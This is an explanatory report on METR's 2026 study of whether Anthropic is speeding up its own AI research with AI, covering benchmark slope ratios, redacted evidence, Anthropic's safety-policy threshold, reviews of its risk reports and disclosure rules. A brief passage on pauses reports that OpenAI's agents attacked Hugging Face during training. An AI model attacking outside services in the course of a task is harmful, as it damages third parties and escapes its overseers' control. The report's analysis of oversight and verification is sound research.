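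## What an outside inspection of Anthropic found

Anthropic keeps several of the records that would best distinguish between the two hypotheses, and in 2026 it let METR study many of them. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

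### What METR saw and what it could publish

Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, headcount, spending on AI agents, and past improvements in algorithmic efficiency. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic also withheld data in a small number of cases.

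Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's full report, which was about 100 pages long, before publication. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its own findings depended on that material. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other AI developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing the exact causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and make the risks worse.

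METR published its chart of benchmark scores, so outsiders can judge whether Anthropic's models have been improving faster. The redactions mostly prevent them from checking the claims that AI caused the speed-up and that nothing obvious will stop it over the next year. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle either claim, because much of it has several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

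### What METR concluded

METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff on the project held this view, though some disagreed. They had thought a clear acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and much of AI progress comes from adding compute.

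The AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, is the closest thing to a direct measurement. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that, by METR's comparison, Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

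METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, and the old rate of progress reflects that growth, so compute could explain a higher rate only if it had started growing faster. But this finding covers only training compute. Anthropic may also have spent more on experiments and on running agents, which could speed up research for as long as the spending kept growing, even if the models stopped getting better.

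METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. METR calls this share substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted.

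METR also saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

Anthropic's own staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, staff using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence because, according to Infobae, people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

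Under Greenblatt's proposed formula, a 12-fold uplift with chips fixed would make research about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55), roughly double METR's estimate. So either staff greatly overestimate their gains, or something besides chips is holding the company back. The doubling between polls would be more informative than the reported uplift itself if the same people had answered the same question both times, since a constant exaggeration would cancel out. But people who get early access to a new model may well be the most enthusiastic users.

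### How to calculate a ratio of slopes

Anthropic calculates the AECI in the same way as Epoch's index but adds its own tests. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes Anthropic's data set as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Too few results connect this data set to Epoch's for scores on the two indices to be directly comparable.

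The scores also depend on which tests Anthropic includes. It used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8 instead of the earlier 25, and *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, by abstatisticalconsulting, found that all the scores on the new plot had changed slightly. Anthropic had published the scores only as a plot, so abstatisticalconsulting had to read the numbers off the image for another paper, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

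To measure acceleration, an analyst plots the scores by date and fits one straight line to the models before October 2025 and another to those after it. The slope of each line is the points gained per year, and the ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. The analyst includes only models that advance the company's frontier, because a cheaper model that scores below an existing one doesn't show how fast the best models are improving.

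Suppose the best score rises from 120 to 144 in the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025, then to 173 over the next 12 months. The first rise is about 15 points a year (24 × 12/19). The second is 29 points a year, about 1.9 times as fast.

The second line is based on only a few models, and the latest ones affect its slope most. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a ratio of 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it added three unreleased models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Even one model can make this much difference. If six models, two months apart, all lay on a line 1.7 times as steep as the old one, a seventh that came two months later and scored five points above the line would raise the ratio to 1.9.

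Adding unreleased models could also distort the comparison, because all but one of them, a model from 2022, come from the last few months. If Anthropic also had stronger models in-house in 2024 and 2025, leaving them out would make the recent slope look steeper. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that two of the unreleased points share their dates with public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At the recent pace of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress, so those two points probably don't distort the result much, though the newest model, Model 4, matters more.

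METR tried other ways of analysing the scores, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the full range of results as 1.1 to 2.9. The table also includes two outside readings that allow for a sudden jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

| Analysis | Later slope divided by earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, with three unreleased models | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's estimate without them | 1.7 |
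| METR's estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's full range | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Jump at Mythos Preview, then a steeper line (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| Jump, then a steeper line (Toby Ord) | 1.4 |

### A jump can look like a steeper slope

A straight line fitted through a sudden jump will be too steep, and there is good reason to think a jump occurred. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the earlier trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from a smaller family of models, scored only about 1.0 above it. If faster research explained all of Mythos Preview's lead, Opus 4.7 should have benefited more. However, Opus 4.7 came out too soon after Mythos Preview to have gained much from research done with it.

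Suppose Anthropic produces a model every two months from October 2025 to October 2026, and its underlying pace stays at the old 15 points a year. Every model from April onwards gets the same one-off 5.8-point bonus. The best straight line through these seven models rises by about 22.5 points a year, so the ratio of slopes is 1.5 even though the underlying pace hasn't changed.

A jump alone therefore can't easily produce 1.9, and dprkay notes that METR's analysis counts against that explanation. But a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as the old one matches the data quite well. The philosopher Toby Ord reads the chart similarly, as a one-off jump followed by a slope 1.4 times the old one. In the example, if the underlying pace rises from 15 to 21 points a year (1.4 times) and the bonus stays the same, the fitted line rises by about 28.5 points a year, or 1.9 times the old pace. Ord's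 reading and METR's figure can therefore describe the same scores.

Under both accounts, Anthropic made unusually fast progress over the past year, but they imply different rates of progress over the next. Anthropic's best score should rise by about another 29 points by October 2027 if the slope has really risen 1.9-fold, but by about 21 if the jump was a one-off and the pace is now 1.4 times the old one. METR's conclusion about training compute is evidence against Mythos Preview being simply a larger training run, but outsiders would need the redacted compute figures to see how much of the jump came from size.

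### Was Anthropic catching up?

When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two interpretations: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic's rivals may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

A small error in the older scores would substantially change the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one. In the example with scores of 120, 144 and 173, suppose the October 2025 model should have scored 147 instead of 144. Correcting this underestimate would raise the earlier slope from 15 to 17 points a year and lower the later one from 29 to 26, so the ratio would drop from 1.9 to 1.5. Anthropic's best public model did trail GPT-5 at the time, so Anthropic had catching up to do, but that doesn't mean the model's score was wrong.

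*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers a more specific explanation. The ECI frontier became about twice as steep in 2024 because OpenAI sped up when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's slope did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the industry frontier should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, which could mean that Anthropic was late in scaling up the same kind of reinforcement learning.

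The most serious challenge to METR's account of the cause is that OpenAI's staff also use agents heavily, yet the company's own version of the index has risen only slightly faster than Epoch's trend for public models. The argument that a one-off cause couldn't have lasted this long is also weaker than it sounds. The faster trend that began with reasoning models in 2024 has lasted about two years, so a change in training methods can evidently speed up progress for longer than Anthropic has sustained its faster pace.

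The timing is also a problem for nostalgebraist's theory. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the change of slope, so the theory only works if Anthropic scaled up this training much later than it adopted it. METR had data on reinforcement learning compute and past efficiency gains, which could show whether that happened, and it still attributed most of the present acceleration to AI. People who trust METR's judgement should give its conclusion some weight, but they can't see whether METR considered this objection in this form or how it answered it.

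### What the index leaves out

All these comparisons use tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. METR warns that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. Naam could not test this at Anthropic as he did at OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released data of the same detail and quality. METR also has evidence pointing the other way, since the AECI has at times grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

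The bias probably matters less for the next year of AI research than for the economy. Much of the work of improving a model is raising a measurable quantity, and agents can practise that. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

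### Is the rate still rising?

Anthropic's pace has quite likely risen well above its old level, although an exact doubling is less certain. In an explosion, the new rate would keep rising. A ratio of two slopes can't show that, because the calculation fits a single straight line to everything after October 2025 and so assumes a constant rate within that year.

Suppose the old pace was 15 points a year and Anthropic gained about 28.5 points in the year to October 2026. It might have progressed at 1.9 times the old pace throughout, or at 1.5 times for six months and then 2.3 times. In April, halfway through, it would be only three points lower in the second case than in the first. An unusually large model, like Mythos Preview, could easily hide that difference.

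The next six months should be more informative. Anthropic's best score would rise by about 14 points if the pace held steady at 1.9 times the old one, and by about 26 if the pace kept growing by half every six months, as in the second history. That difference should be large enough to detect even if the scores are noisy.

There are hints of a further rise. METR says its estimate might be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently increased. Published estimates have also gone up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts the figure in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 at no less than 1.5, and later estimates were 1.7 and then 1.9. But each estimate covers nearly the same period, with newer models added at the end, so the three don't show the pace at different times. The newest models must have been somewhat above the earlier trend line.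 An explosion would produce that result, but so would one unusually strong model.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. The version that took effect in July 2026 includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused this, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its internal AI development more closely by the time it crosses the threshold.

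An acceleration can cross the threshold well before AI does all the research. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the company's argument for overlooking this possibility. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but did not think the report's evidence showed this.

The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up below twofold, but a private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low. But the company added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have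 been a more informative description.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later said the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then.

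By early November, Anthropic had moved closer to that view, saying in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment within weeks.

Part of this disagreement comes from the wording, since METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and the policy refers to overall capabilities. The baselines also differ. METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, when it suspects Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much was 17 points a year instead of 15, Anthropic would need 34 points a year to meet the threshold, and its current rate is about 29. But the policy also counts a doubling the company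 expects, so Anthropic could cross the threshold before its measured pace had doubled, if it believed the pace was about to rise. Since the prospectus says this may be imminent, the company will have to explain in its next assessment what it expects and when.

### Forecasts after the report

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR published its report. According to Mowshowitz, the AI Futures Project now thinks an AI that can fully automate AI research will more likely than not arrive in 2027, while he puts the chance somewhat below half. Christiano, who gave his 6-to-12-month warning in the same weeks, also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

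Greenblatt had stated beforehand what would change his mind. His April paper for Redwood Research, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, put the true gain in researchers' speed at about 1.55-fold. He thought a fourfold gain very unlikely, but said it would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. If he became convinced of such a gain, his median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding would fall from four years to about 1.3. METR's best guess is a twofold speed-up, 80% of it due to AI. That puts AI's effect at about 1.8-fold, slightly above the 1.75 he had predicted from a fourfold gain. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

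These revisions don't add to the evidence that progress is still accelerating, because they respond to the same report and mostly to the same few scores. Forecasts also depend heavily on what people assume happens next. Cotra warns that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Her warning applies if the acceleration compounds, and METR's two slopes aren't enough to tell whether it does. Mowshowitz, who takes the short forecasts seriously, worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He also asks why they needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their own pace.

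## Why a firm's internal progress is hard to verify

Before METR began its work inside Anthropic, outsiders could judge the company's pace only from the models it released and from what it chose to tell them. Both can make progress look faster or slower than it is.

### The best models may stay inside

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research skills for their own use. Twenty gave a clear view on the narrower question of whether companies would release models that can speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models in-house, four expected public release, and six gave mixed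 answers, for example that it would vary by company.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, which came up in 12 interviews, was that selling such a model would help competitors. Another, which came up in ten, was the shortage of chips, since a chip that is serving customers can't run experiments. One former employee of a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. The need for money, which also came up in ten interviews, was a reason to expect companies to sell the model. A startup founder said that the laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and that investors want to see revenue grow.

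Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole. The reasons have proved more reliable, and both sets of reasons were visible in 2026. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public but released Claude Fable 5, and 80,000 Hours describes the three recent unreleased models in METR's study as better than any the public has seen.

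A company can also sell a weaker version of what it has. One interviewee expected laboratories to build a large model, keep it in-house, and use it to train smaller, cheaper models for customers. Tests of the cheaper models would then give only a lower bound on what the company can do. Even with the same model, a company can do more than its customers because it can run many more copies for longer. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute with their models as ordinary users do.

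### How pauses and delays distort the trend

Companies may also hold models back for safety. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it suspended further training of its most capable models, and The Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October.

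A training pause slows a company's actual progress, while withholding a finished model slows only the progress that outsiders can see. At Epoch's rate of 14 ECI points a year, two weeks without progress sets a company back about half a point, which is too little for anyone to notice. If a company withholds a record-setting model for three months, the public record could fall about 3.5 points behind.

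The delay between training and release affects the measured rate of progress only when it changes, because a constant delay moves every model to a later date by the same amount. Suppose a company gains 15 points a year internally, and its delay grows from one month to five over a year. The models it releases in that year represent only eight months of research, so the public sees a gain of ten points.

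| True gain in a year | Public gain if the delay is constant | Public gain if the delay grows by four months | Public gain if the delay shrinks by four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| 30 points | 30 | 20 | 40 |

If the company doubled its pace from 15 to 30 while its release delay grew by four months, its public scores would rise only a third faster than before. A company that released its backlog would appear to speed up by a third even if its research pace had not changed.

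By the same arithmetic, a company whose true pace doubled could keep the public trend unchanged only by lengthening its release delay by six months every year. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, two of Anthropic's unreleased models were only about three weeks of progress ahead of public models with the same dates. Delays of that size could hide a small acceleration but not a doubling, although Anthropic's newest model may be further ahead.

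### METR's review of a risk report

Another way to check a company is to examine the evidence behind its claims. METR did this for Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published the results in May. In the report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, mainly because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was also far from automating other sciences.

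Models had already saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is largely about why the survey could not support that conclusion.

The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, they would have unanimously chosen that answer. For a risk this serious, readers need to know whether the chance is closer to 45% or 1%. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

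Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic messaged them directly to ask what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly said so. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard. But Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied a higher risk. Anyone who had misread the question and answered too low had no chance to reconsider, so the follow-ups could only make the model look safer.

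The form may also have influenced people. At the start, they read that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for ruling its next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered these minor problems, along with the small sample. It was more concerned that employees, especially those who had spent little time with the model, might be bad at judging such things, as the programmers in its 2025 trial had been.

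METR also found gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic gave no explicit argument that automation would reach AI research before fields such as biology or cybersecurity. It also assumed that a model unable to automate research fully could not speed it up dramatically. METR's counterexample was a model that does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people choose the overall direction. Such a model could make progress far faster than before and still fail Anthropic's test for full automation.

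METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence from outside the risk report. It had run its own tests on Opus 4.6, and people had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. If a company never released a model, there would be no evidence from public use.

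Timing was also a problem. METR started on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final drafts on 27 April. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover. Such reviews can lag behind the models that matter most, and the same lag misses more when progress is faster. For example, METR's November review of the next risk report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. If progress were twice as fast as before, that gap would hold more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

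### Measures that do not match and causes that overlap

AI laboratories have no common way to measure how fast they are progressing. Anthropic wants others to regularly publish figures like its R&D Automation Index, but Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to grade AI's work. Until one exists, each company chooses what to measure and over what period. Anthropic disclosed that about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform in August, but outsiders cannot tell how many researchers' work that equals. It also reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, but that figure covers only one week in July.

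The same set of scores can give very different estimates of acceleration, depending on where an analyst assumes the trend changed. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives Anthropic's estimates from the time of Mythos Preview. If the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. If it changes at the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28-fold. The larger figure would be a poor forecast because it mainly reflects a jump of about eight points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic published both estimates, but a company that wanted to alarm or reassure people could have published only one.

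People who agree on the pace of a company's progress could still disagree about the cause. Suppose a company doubles its research staff and gives everyone better AI agents in the same year, and its progress then becomes twice as fast. The speedup could come from the new staff, the agents, or both. The company's past records can't separate the two effects if it has always expanded its staff and improved its agents at the same time. Comparing teams that received the agents at different times would help, unless the company gave them first to the teams already making the fastest progress.

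Outsiders faced this problem with Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd accepted that AI was making researchers more productive but thought the effect was probably too small to explain the new model. METR's later estimate of about 80% is compatible with his view because it is for October, and METR also found that AI's contribution had grown over time.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

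Companies have a motive to exaggerate when they speak to investors. KSL reported that Anthropic was about to hold what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Some of the more sceptical researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw the same motive in all the leading laboratories, which answer to investors rather than academic reviewers.

A company has a motive to understate its progress when a high figure would oblige it to act, as a doubling of the pace would under Anthropic's safety policy. The public and private versions of the August risk report describe the same models, so later progress can't explain why only the private one called a doubling plausible. This difference doesn't prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, because even its private central estimate was just below a doubling, but readers of the public version did not learn how close to a doubling the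 estimate was.

Anthropic stated in its prospectus that it might soon reach the threshold. This could be a boast, because a prospectus has to attract buyers, or a warning, because a company can face lawsuits if it leaves out a serious risk. Outsiders therefore can't correct for bias by always adjusting a company's figures in the same direction.

### What outsiders can piece together

Outsiders have tried to infer internal progress from things that companies cannot easily hide. Release dates are the easiest to collect but are weak evidence of progress. A company that releases models twice as often might be improving twice as fast or dividing the same progress into smaller steps.

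Chip purchases show how much computing a company can use in total, but not how it divides the chips among customers, training runs and experiments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, mentions Anthropic deals for $500 billion of compute. Spending on that scale makes a future speed-up more likely but doesn't show whether AI would cause it. A speed-up could also happen without showing up in chip purchases, as may have happened at Anthropic, where METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

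Hiring is even harder to interpret. If AI takes over junior research work, a company could hire fewer people while making faster progress. A professor in the interview study expected companies to need fewer researchers for this reason. A company with plenty of money might instead hire more people to direct its AI agents. Job advertisements would be more informative if outsiders could compare them with how much research each person completes, but only the company has that record.

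The best outside measure is probably a backdated score. Once a company releases a model, researchers can test it and plot the score at the date its training ended rather than its release date. This removes the distortion caused by changing delays between training and release. The company has to disclose the training date or let the researchers do so, as Anthropic let METR do for its three recent unreleased models. But the correction comes months late, and developers may keep improving a model after its main training run, so the score could overstate how capable the model was when that run ended. Models that the company never releases would still be missing.

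### What the disclosure rules provide

Governments and companies have created several channels for information about AI development to leave a laboratory, but most were designed to reveal dangers rather than how fast development is moving.

| Arrangement | What it provides | Does it show the pace of internal research? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, reports on new models, and confidential summaries to the state of risks from internal use | Only if a company's risk assessment happens to cover it |
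| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Not directly |
| EU code of practice | Risk reports to the EU's AI Office, and documentation that includes training compute | It shows one input, mostly to officials |
| White House accord | A voluntary promise of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Only if the auditor examines it and can publish |
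| Embedded evaluators | Outside staff working within a company | Potentially, depending on their terms |

Of these laws, SB 53 comes closest to making internal progress verifiable, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. A company's summary could tell California that the company considers automated research a serious risk. But the law does not require companies to report a rate of progress, and the public does not see the summaries. The EU's information on training compute would help rule out one explanation for a speed-up, but METR needed far more to reach its estimate for Anthropic. None of these laws requires companies to report the compute needed to reach a fixed score, or the other metrics that Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed.

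Companies' own rules have gaps too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its "frontier compliance framework", which is separate from its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal use. Calvin also objected to a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Amodei replied by listing safety measures that had cost the company money, including its support for SB 53. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but *Anthropic Risk Report*, also on thezvi, notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

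Embedded evaluators could provide much better data if their contracts allow it. The terms have varied a lot so far. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's May review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. Anthropic also had a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic removed nothing from either review. By November METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but not most of the evidence it had found useful.

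Anthropic has since promised embedded evaluators fuller access, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said METR's November study was separate from this programme but a good illustration of why evaluators are useful. Evaluators could show the pace of research only if they regularly saw scores for unreleased models and were free to publish at least the trend.

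### Secrecy and access

McCandlish's argument for secrecy is strongest for specific techniques. If the redacted evidence shows that one change in training produced much of Anthropic's speed-up, competitors could copy that change once the evidence was published, and the whole industry would move faster with less time for safety work. That danger can be real even though Anthropic also profits from secrecy.

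The argument is much weaker for measurements of pace. From a dated list of test scores, a competitor can learn that faster progress is possible but not how to achieve it, and Anthropic has already allowed METR to publish such a chart. Training dates and a regular score for the best internal model would reveal little more. Figures on how Anthropic divides its compute or how quickly its algorithms improve are harder to judge, because they might show a competitor where to look for improvements.

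Secrecy also causes problems. Infobae reports that METR admits the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal. Outsiders cannot test whether Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI's earlier training methods, and governments have to decide how urgently to act without knowing what the 80% figure is based on. Almost all the researchers in the interview study favoured some form of transparency, but they disagreed about fixed limits on what AI may do. One explained that the more concrete a limit becomes, the less it captures the risk people are worried about. A single published measure of speed could have the same problem, because companies would have a reason to manage the number, particularly if it triggers obligations.

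The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* supports the idea. Legislators could then see the full report without Anthropic's competitors seeing it. Anthropic could also release the redacted evidence after a year or so, which would let other researchers check METR's reasoning. Several interviewees doubted that laboratories can keep their advantages secret for long, because staff change jobs and other companies make the same discoveries. If they are right, a delayed release would give competitors little they didn't already know.

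A second team of evaluators could provide a check sooner. METR's conclusions depend partly on what information it requested and received, as its changing view of the bottlenecks showed. If another team independently examined the same records and also attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, the figure would be more credible even with the evidence redacted. If the second team attributed 30% to AI, outsiders would learn that the evidence is not enough to establish how much of the acceleration AI caused.

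## What deployment and spending show

Outsiders cannot read Anthropic's redacted evidence, but they can see how many firms use AI, what customers pay for it and how much AI companies spend on chips. These figures provide a separate test from measures of capability, because models can improve quickly while most firms keep working as before. Adoption can also accelerate while models improve at a steady rate, since a firm that had no use for last year's model may find this year's just good enough.

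### Why use can lag behind capability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy, limits how fast AI can change the world. Researchers invent methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work, which is usually the slowest part. The standard example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. That took decades, and better motors would not have sped it up much.

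The usual reply is that AI companies hardly need to wait for diffusion. Their staff know a new model's faults and can use it as soon as it works, without approval from a purchasing department or a regulator. Anthropic reported in its prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that the company also warned investors that using AI in its research might make its models advance faster than its safety measures.

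The reply is right about research but omits funding. Chips cost far more than AI companies earn, so the companies need customers, or investors who expect customers. The loop in which revenue from better models pays for more chips can only go as fast as customers adopt AI. The data series below measure that adoption.

| Series | If the rate has settled at a higher level | If growth is feeding on itself | What limits it |
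|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | The odds rise by the same factor each quarter | The factor grows | 100% of firms |
| Weekly users | They grow by a steady percentage, then level off | The percentage grows | World population |
| Revenue | Each doubling takes the same time | Each doubling takes less time | Customers' budgets and the supply of chips |
| Capital spending | It grows by the same percentage each year | The percentage grows, and AI revenue pays for it | Credit, and the output of chip and memory factories |
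| Data-centre power | Gigawatts grow by the same percentage each year | The percentage grows | Grid connections and generators |
| Price of a fixed level of performance | Each halving takes the same time | Each halving takes less time | The cost of chips and electricity |

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that the Bureau has changed the question twice. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then asked about AI in "any of its business functions", and the new wording raised the share to over 17%.

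On this broader question, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October. These figures come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the Census data published by the consultancy Kent Applied. Single surveys are noisy, but an average of six consecutive surveys covers the whole sample once, because each business answers only once every 12 weeks.

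| Six surveys, by last day covered | Average share using AI | Rise in percentage points | Rise in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 to 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | – | – |
| 8 February to 19 April | 18.9% | 1.0 | 7% |
| 3 May to 12 July | 20.8% | 1.9 | 13% |
| 26 July to 4 October | 23.3% | 2.5 | 16% |

Adoption has been speeding up. Ordinary S-shaped adoption also gains more percentage points each quarter at this stage, but the odds of adoption have risen by a growing factor as well, as in the "feeding on itself" column of the first table. However, this pattern rests on only three increases, and the first six surveys include the Christmas holidays. The pattern also doesn't show what caused it, since cheaper models, better coding agents and firms copying their rivals could all have the same effect without AI-driven research.

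The evidence for an earlier speed-up is weaker. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two straight lines to the answers to the original question and found that the slope rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Poleg estimated that date from the data and calls the result exploratory.

Short dips in this series have misled people before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use at companies with 250 or more staff seemed to fall from about 14% to 12%. On the broader question, Willison finds that the share for such companies rose from about 30% in February 2026 to about 41% in October.

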